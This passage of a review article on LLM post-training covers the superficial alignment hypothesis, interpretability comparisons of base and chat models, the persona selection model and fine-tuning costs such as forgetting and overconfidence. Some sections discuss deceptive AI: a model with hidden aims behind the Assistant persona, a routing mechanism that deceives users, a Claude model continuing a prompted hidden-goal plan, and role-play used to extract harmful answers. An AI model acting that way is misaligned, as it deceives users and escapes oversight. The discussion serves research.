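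Lambert objects that LIMA drew a conclusion about post-training as a whole from a study of chat style, the main concern of academic post-training in 2023. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval, but often don't help with harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also teach base models to write out long chains of reasoning, and they then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests.

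He nevertheless thinks that post-training mostly draws out behaviour latent in the base model, partly because it can now work with so little data. Developers once tried to teach mathematics with up to 14.3 million supervised examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now does far better. So few problems should not have been enough if the training had to supply the skill itself.

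This repeats the argument from small data and has the same gap, because training on a few thousand problems can involve many attempts and a lot of compute. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. Under that assumption, almost any gain can count as elicitation.

### Measuring adaptation by program length

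Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the dispute has lasted because nobody defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Their 2026 paper replaces these words with a quantity called task complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task:

C(T, δ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score and P a program. If the program may also use a model with parameters θ, without counting them in its length, the quantity becomes

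C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P with θ on T ≥ δ }

To reach 90% accuracy on school mathematics problems, for example, a program without a language model would need code to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program with access to a good model might need little more than a well-chosen prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

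In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small, even at a high δ. The definition doesn't refer to style, and the program can change the model's prompt, its output layer or all of its parameters.

Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. The researchers built programs in three ways, which correspond to the usual arguments for the hypothesis:

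| Method | What the program contains | What it does with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, fine-tunes the model and answers |
| Parameters | The numbers in a LoRA update | Adds them to the model and answers |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt with a few examples | Puts it before each question |

The compression uses the model itself. A token that the model gives a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits that text adds to the program. Each parameter in an ordinary LoRA update takes 16 bits.

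### What the measurements show

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Just running a base model takes a script of 2,952 bits, so the improvement took only about 1,400 more. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

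Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The models needed much longer programs to follow precise instructions, reaching their best scores on IFEval with slightly more than 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, training examples scored highest at medium lengths, and LoRA updates scored highest among the longest programs. All three methods give points on one curve of score against program length, so LIMA, LoRA and URIAL now look like parts of the same argument.

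The researchers compared models at different points in their training. With random parameters, the best program for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained model, the best program scored 67.6% but was about 5 × 10⁶ bits long. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly improved the score. Pretraining made a high score possible, and post-training made a very short program enough to reach it.

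The results for SmolLM3 support the hypothesis less. Its GSM8K score levelled off only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the entire fine-tuned model. The shortest program that reaches this score is almost certainly much shorter. The paper puts its largest fine-tuning dataset at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program containing the dataset and the training code could in principle rebuild the same model.

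### Replies to the critics, and limits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more examples, but they don't think it contradicts the hypothesis. They argue that a fairly high score needs a few kilobytes of information, while a very high one may need an arbitrarily large amount. They give the same reply to Lambert.

The reply is sound, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Refuting it would require deciding how short a program must be, and how high it must score, before adaptation counts as superficial. The researchers see no principled way to choose these numbers, so they study the whole curve instead. Their curves are informative but don't settle whether adaptation is superficial.

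In response to Chen and colleagues, they retrained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B for GSM8K. The resulting program was much longer than others that scored better. They see no reason why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial. The two groups are measuring different things, the location of a change in the network and the number of bits it takes, so a correction to a model's arithmetic can lie deep in the network and still take very few bits.

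Program length also can't show whether training elicited an existing ability or created a new one. The 100 worked combinations in Qu's experiment would fit into a very short program, so the resulting skill would count as superficial, even though the model had never shown it before. The new definition supports the claim that adaptation takes little information, but doesn't settle whether adaptation adds abilities.

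The measured program lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter program may exist for any score. Finding one could only favour the hypothesis, because it would make adaptation look smaller. The lengths exclude the code in Python libraries, which count as part of the machine. They also exclude the work of finding the program, so a prompt of a few hundred bits may be the product of a long search.

A more basic problem is that they can't estimate C(T, δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without a model. Half of the hypothesis, that the tasks are complex without a model, is therefore plausible but not measured. The near-zero mathematics scores of the randomly initialised models support it but don't prove it, since a short program of a quite different kind might exist.

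The comparison before and after post-training is flawed because post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for the two main tests, GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly explain why such short programs were enough afterwards. They also tested the models on translation and logical inference to separate out this effect.

Midtraining also complicates the comparison. The researchers took their pretrained models from the end of the first training stage, before the developers added large amounts of instruction data in midtraining. Their results for base models are therefore more convincing than results from a finished Olmo 3 base model would be. But some of the drop in program length that they attribute to post-training may come from midtraining.

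## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Program length measures how much information it takes to adapt a model, but not what that information does inside the network. If a developer has released versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, researchers can compare their weights (the trained parameters) and their activations (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text).

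### Which layers change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because both include a version that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

One of their measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model and layer, a table K records how similar the activations for each text are to those for every other text, after subtracting averages. The score measures how well the base model's table agrees with the fine-tuned model's:

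CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_base(i, j) K_SFT(i, j) / √( Σᵢⱼ K_base(i, j)² × Σᵢⱼ K_SFT(i, j)² )

A score of 1 means both models arrange the texts in the same pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 of 64 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the end. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on a further dataset, the weights in its attention matrices also changed more at the end, about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

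Even 0.94 is a high score, so fine-tuning left most of the model's internal organisation unchanged. Some of the late rise in the activation differences is expected, because each layer adds its output to what it receives, so small early changes accumulate. But the largest changes also come in the layers where the network turns its processing into a choice of words. When Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token from each layer's output, accuracy on MMLU text was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then climbed above 60%. The location of the largest changes fits Chen and colleagues' finding that retraining the output layer alone reproduced a chat model's refusals and much of its truthfulness.

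Training only the late layers worked badly in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. They divided each model into five equal blocks of layers, put LoRA updates in some of the blocks, and tested the result on GSM8K.

| OLMo 2 model | LoRA in all blocks | Best selection | Blocks in that selection, counted from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 28% | 37.5% | second |
| 13 billion | 27% | 30% | second to fourth |
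| 32 billion | 29% | 32% | second and third |

Training only the last block of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5%, against 19% for training all blocks. Training only the first block of the 13-billion-parameter model also gave a poor result, 22%. A layer can evidently change a lot without being the best place to teach a skill, perhaps because a small change in the middle of the network affects every later layer.

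The size of the advantage is doubtful. The researchers compared many selections of blocks and highlighted the best, which biases the comparison in favour of selective tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model oddly outperformed one more than four times its size. They also call the smaller model's best block "upper-middle", although their notation places it second from the input.

Zhao and colleagues propose that new information overwrites old knowledge in the last layers but joins it in the middle ones. To test this, they moved blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. This is thin evidence, because differences this small could easily be noise. Laubrock's experiment is a better guide to what moving layers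 can do. There, the first 8 of 32 layers were enough to change a model's judgments of textbook summaries, which points to the early part of the network.

### Features found only in the chat version

Measures of distance can't show what the changed activations represent. For that, researchers break activations down into features, directions that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a joke. A crosscoder, a method that Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one list of features for two models at once. It approximates the activations h of each model as

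h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + a constant

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + a constant

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text so far, which is the same for both models, and dⱼ is the feature's direction, which is separate for each model. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any given text. If a feature's direction has shrunk to zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

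Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of them were also in the base model.

The error comes from the penalty that keeps features few. For each feature, the penalty is its strength times the combined length of its two directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, shortening its direction there to zero can save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, at no extra penalty. To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposed chat feature and calculated the multiple of it, β, that best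 accounts for each model's activations. They then compared the two:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated two versions of the ratio, one for each kind of error. They also trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 at a time, instead of penalising their length. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found passed both tests.

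These features are easy to interpret. Several relate to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another to statements based on stereotypes. Others respond when the user says something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for an answer of a certain length. One feature responds to questions about personal experience, especially the model's own. Its activation reached 57 on a question about when the model had been scared, but only 16 on a question about when people are scared.

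About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the tokens of the chat template. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. This gap was more than three times as large at the start of a response as on average, as the token-by-token comparison of base and chat models would predict. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap for the first nine tokens they measured in each response, and 59% for whole responses. Among the features that looked most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half 6%. Using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else did as well as that top half or slightly better. Much of what makes the model an assistant therefore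 seems to happen at the template tokens around the user's message, before the response begins.

But the list of features is incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder didn't describe had at least as much effect as the part it did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish features that fine-tuning created from features that the base model already had but used in other circumstances. The second case may be common. In the original crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one from each model, that point in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features mostly respond to different texts, so the two models seem to encode the same concept but use it in different places.

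### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves a much more obvious mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for experiments. Twenty were trained on documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes, six on harmful advice, and six to give hints about a secret word. The last was trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for cats and acquired the same preference.

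The method is simple. The researchers ran each model, before and after the narrow fine-tuning, on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (h_after − h_before) at token j

When the researchers translated δ into the 20 tokens it most resembled, between 20% and 80% of them were relevant to the training data, even though the passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The researchers also added δ to a model's activations while it wrote. With δ added, the cat model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about a cosy cat coffee.

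To check that they weren't reading meaning into these results, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5, which could also ask each model five questions, identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, but with 50 questions, it identified the subject for 39%.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. This increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, so favouring the subject did help there. On ordinary web text, the same change reduced the loss in two of the models, as one would expect from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had drifted so far from its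 original that almost any replacement disrupted it.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less thoroughly, and this was clearest in the Llama model.

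Chat fine-tuning left little or no such trace, plausibly because its examples cover so many subjects that they share almost nothing a model could overfit to. The researchers therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as typical. Safety researchers often build a model with a known fault, as a stand-in for faults that might arise in ordinary post-training, and test whether their methods can find it. A method that succeeds may only be detecting the model's constant bias towards one subject, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The warning also applies to experiments in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour, since six of the 33 models came from that research.

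### The persona selection model

The features that distinguish Gemma's chat model from its base model, such as those for refusing requests and answering questions about itself, would make sense as parts of a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of post-training. All three work at Anthropic, and they note that others had proposed similar ideas since 2022.

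Their account starts with pretraining, in which a model has to represent what the people in a novel, an interview or a forum argument want, believe and know in order to predict the next line. A base model therefore learns to write as many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional robots.

In the chat format, the model predicts the next turn of a speaker called the Assistant. The format doesn't specify what the Assistant is like, so a base model's predictions include several possibilities at once, in which the Assistant may be helpful, rude or manipulative.

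Post-training narrows these possibilities. Marks and colleagues describe each training example, with input x and response y, as evidence about who the Assistant is. In the notation of probability, this amounts to

p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(persona) × p(y | x, persona)

Training on a response makes the personas that would have given it more probable, and the others less. Suppose a base model gives a 20% probability to a patient expert and 80% to a bored forum user, and the expert is ten times as likely as the forum user to give a particular careful answer. After training on one such answer, the expert's probability is 71%, and after two it is 96%. These numbers are only illustrative, and gradient training doesn't literally do this calculation. But they show how a small number of examples could change behaviour a lot, as LIMA's thousand did, if the base model can already produce the character.

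The last premise is that the resulting persona largely determines how an AI assistant behaves, so one can predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues still allow that post-training can teach new abilities, such as Anthropic's format for calling tools, which no character in the pretraining data could have known. They think the model then learns that the Assistant knows the format. They also don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, or that the model always writes as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat template, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with lines of file metadata.

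### The evidence for it

Some of the evidence concerns how training generalises. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many statements saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. This makes sense if the model writes a character and uses whatever it has learned about that character. The same account could also explain why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, since a person who does one bad thing is more likely to do others.

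Other evidence comes from odd things that assistants write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a goal, it continued with a plan about making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Anthropic had no reason to train for any of this, and all of it is common in human writing. These examples show that material from pretraining affects the Assistant. They are weaker evidence that a single character organises its behaviour, because a model that only repeats common phrases might also write "our ancestors".

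Features inside the models give stronger evidence that fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that features found in a base model usually still work in its post-trained version. Features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary human text make the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic when researchers add them to its activations. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will mostly find the old ones and overestimate how much fine-tuning reuses.

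### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It examines how three chat models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, represent different characters. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions, discarded the responses in which the model didn't play the role, and averaged its activations over the rest. They also recorded the model's activations when it answered the same questions without playing a role.

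The average activations for the roles vary in many ways, but one direction accounts for more of the variation than any other. In all three models, it has fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other. The model's default Assistant lies almost at the professional extreme, while on the other main directions it is somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the assistant axis as

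v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation over all fully played roles)

This is close to the main direction of variation, though not identical to it.

Moving a model's activations along v changes the identity it gives in its answers. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen3 32B normally gives its own name and maker. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When they were pushed further, its answer described praying to the god of the code. Pushing activations toward the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a harmful character to get a harmful answer.

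To see whether post-training created this axis, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When they pushed the models towards the Assistant end, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often described people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions about personality more often mentioned traits such as friendliness and kindness. In its summary of the work, Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may inherit properties from these kinds of people.

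This partly supports the persona selection model. Lu and colleagues steered the base models with an axis taken from chat models. For Gemma, they also mapped the roles in the base model and got nearly the same main directions, but the text it processed came from the chat version. The results show that the base model already has a direction that separates helpful professionals from other speakers, but not that it already has the Assistant. Lu and colleagues think post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The directions that distinguish roles also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Most of the rest probably reflects the text's topic and sentence structure.

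Post-training only loosely keeps a model near the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues tested models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model's activations were from the Assistant, the more harmful its answers to later requests tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant but demons gave more harmful answers.

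The researchers could partly prevent this by raising the activations along v to a minimum level whenever they fell below it. In the two models they tested, this reduced harmful answers to prompts with harmful characters by nearly 60%, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. The axis therefore affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

### Whether anything outside the persona has aims

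Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post, expresses confidence that the account covers an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less certain about two points, including whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own, separate from those of the characters it writes.

Marks and colleagues set out a range of answers. At one extreme, the model is like an actor who has plans of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. People often draw this actor as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, because its aims might be nothing like a human's. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated character has aims.

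An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model writes. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its user although neither character lies, so studying each character separately would not reveal the deception.

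The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* says that training the persona is not enough if something else drives the model's behaviour, but that it may be most of what developers need if the operating-system view is right.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means solving a probability problem with dice, which Claude prefers, and tails means writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model must continue the user's turn, not the Assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

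So post-training changed the model's predictions about how a coin lands when someone else flips it. This rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which the model predicts text neutrally and only the Assistant has preferences. But it doesn't show that there is a separate agent. The Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would prefer.

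The other open question is whether the account will still hold after much more post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that reusing characters is the easiest way for a model to fit post-training data, which consists almost entirely of dialogues in which someone behaves like a helpful, knowledgeable person. They also expect that much larger post-training will make a model more likely to develop something new. Networks that start from random parameters can master chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to copy. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but this is only an impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their post considers the question especially important because, in the AI 2027 scenario, training for agency starts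 to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining. Cursor's Composer models already use more compute for such training than for pretraining.

### Selection or new mechanisms

The main alternative is that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, and some evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which small pretrained models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch, though models in another experiment struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They also accept the chat-only features in Gemma as a sign that post-training teaches something new, but note that these make up less than 1% of the features Minder and colleagues examined.

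The persona selection model allows for new features and abilities, so finding them can't by itself decide between the two views, which differ on whether what is new belongs to a character. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the coin-flip test while suppressing the features that mark the Assistant. If the bias towards heads is only the Assistant's preferences leaking into the user's turn, it should disappear. If the bias remained whichever character the model was writing, and researchers could trace it to features with no counterpart in the base model, that would be strong evidence for a separate mechanism.

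Researchers could also change which characters appear in the pretraining data. If post-training selects from existing characters, removing one type should make it harder to train an assistant of that type with the same post-training, whereas it should make little difference if post-training builds the behaviour itself. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment of roughly this kind, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data led to a worse-behaved assistant after post-training, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones led to a better-behaved assistant. This favours selection, but it concerns general good and bad conduct, of which pretraining data contains many examples. A harder test would use a trait that hardly any character has, such as being comfortable with many copies of oneself. The test is also getting harder to run on ordinary base models, because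 recent web text contains so much about earlier chatbots that a new base model may already have learned the Assistant character from it.

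## What fine-tuning makes worse

Turning a model into an assistant can make it worse at other tasks, too sure of its answers, less varied in its writing, and more likely to make false statements, flatter users, or answer at needless length. The loss of ability on other tasks and the errors caused by training on unfamiliar facts come largely from supervised fine-tuning. Flattery comes mostly from preference training, while both stages make models overconfident and less varied. Some of these losses come with changes that developers wanted.

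### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as wanted can make it worse at other tasks, a loss called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found one when they ran InstructGPT on standard language tests. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no solved examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage, and in SQuADv2 and DROP it answers questions about a text.

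| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Preference training with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered more than two thirds of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it hardly helped on DROP.

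Part of the loss on DROP probably comes from the length of the answers. The correct answers are only a few words, such as an age range, and an assistant tends to write more. With solved examples in the prompt, which show the expected form, the supervised model scored 35.9, GPT-3 35.3 and the final InstructGPT 33.3. But the model trained on preferences without pretraining text still scored only 27.8, so answer length doesn't explain all of its loss.

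When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty for drifting from the supervised model to 100 times its usual strength, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't recover, and its reward fell sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers everything else the model had learned to predict.

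More recent models gain far more from post-training than they lose, at least on tests that developers care about. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models were well behind in mathematics and in following precise instructions, but close on a test of knowledge. Because the comparison uses roughly the top 2% of post-trained models, it shows what good post-training can achieve but gives little evidence of how much careless fine-tuning harms a model.

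### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning causes more forgetting. They trained existing assistants on one new task at a time, using correct answers from a larger Llama model for supervised fine-tuning and the model's own attempts for reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

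| New task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | RL, gain | RL, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They argue that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among answers the model already gives, while imitation can pull it towards text it would hardly ever write. Removing the drift penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it.

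Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a way to predict how much a model will forget. They measure the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on prompts from the new task. This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they also worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the model's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so imitation itself was not the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the rule sometimes failed in their experiments.

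In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a reply from November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach attribute much of the forgetting to badly chosen training settings. They repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and supervised fine-tuning then matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. They also trained a Qwen model on chemistry questions. With the settings that gave the best chemistry score, the model gained 36.8 points in chemistry and lost 8.5 elsewhere, while with slightly gentler settings it gained 34.6 and lost 1.4.

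This is strong evidence against the largest estimates of forgetting, but it doesn't remove the difference between the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best results from dozens of settings for each method. When Joshi and colleagues trained on bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9 points even with its best settings. A method that trains on the model's own outputs lowered them by 5.4 points and improved the exam score more.

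How much a model forgets depends on the training examples as well as the settings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. On one hard science test, the smaller Qwen3 model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a very simple mathematical model. Correct examples also have a style, and learning that style can shift predictions that were already right.

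Most of these experiments with language models add a narrow skill to a finished assistant, so they show little about how much a base model forgets during instruction tuning on many kinds of task. They also don't show how much of the loss is permanent. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss was on tests where the model has to write an answer, such as programming, and that multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. The model may therefore still have the knowledge but use it less well.

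### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the probability it gives to its answers matches how often they are right. Of all the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts n answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

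Pretraining encourages calibration because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Rewards have a different effect. Imagine a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model's probabilities say so. Give a reward of 1 for a right answer and set β, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.1. The best model under the objective for preference training multiplies each probability by exp(average reward/β), so the odds of A over B go from 7 to 3 up to

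(0.7 / 0.3) × exp((0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1) ≈ 127

After fine-tuning, the model gives answer A a probability of more than 99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. Choosing A every time earns the most reward, so the model's probabilities no longer measure its uncertainty.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that post-training raised the model's calibration error on part of the MMLU exam from 0.007 to 0.074. But calibration varies a lot among post-trained models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two of them on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

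Later models are still overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to the conversation format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

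Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated by this measure, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration. Reasoning step by step breaks it too. The paper's explanation is that a base model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, which is hard if the answer depends on a long calculation still to come.

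The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the token scores by a number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Further supervised fine-tuning can also help. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The training data were correct answers the model had written itself and examples of judging answers. *BaseCal* (2026), however, lists ordinary instruction tuning, along with preference training, as a cause of overconfidence. The difference probably lies in the data, since examples of judging answers train the model directly on how often it is right. *CALIBER* (2026) instead adds rewards for accurate confidence to the reinforcement learning itself.

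### Variety

The same objective also narrows what a model writes. Suppose a base model gives five opening lines for a story a 20% chance each, and a reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, training multiplies that line's probability relative to the others by e³, or about 20. Its share rises to 83%, even though people may have preferred it only slightly.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

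B = exp(H), where H is the average over all steps of −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model always chooses among k equally likely tokens, B is k. In the story example, B for the choice of opening falls from 5 to about 2.

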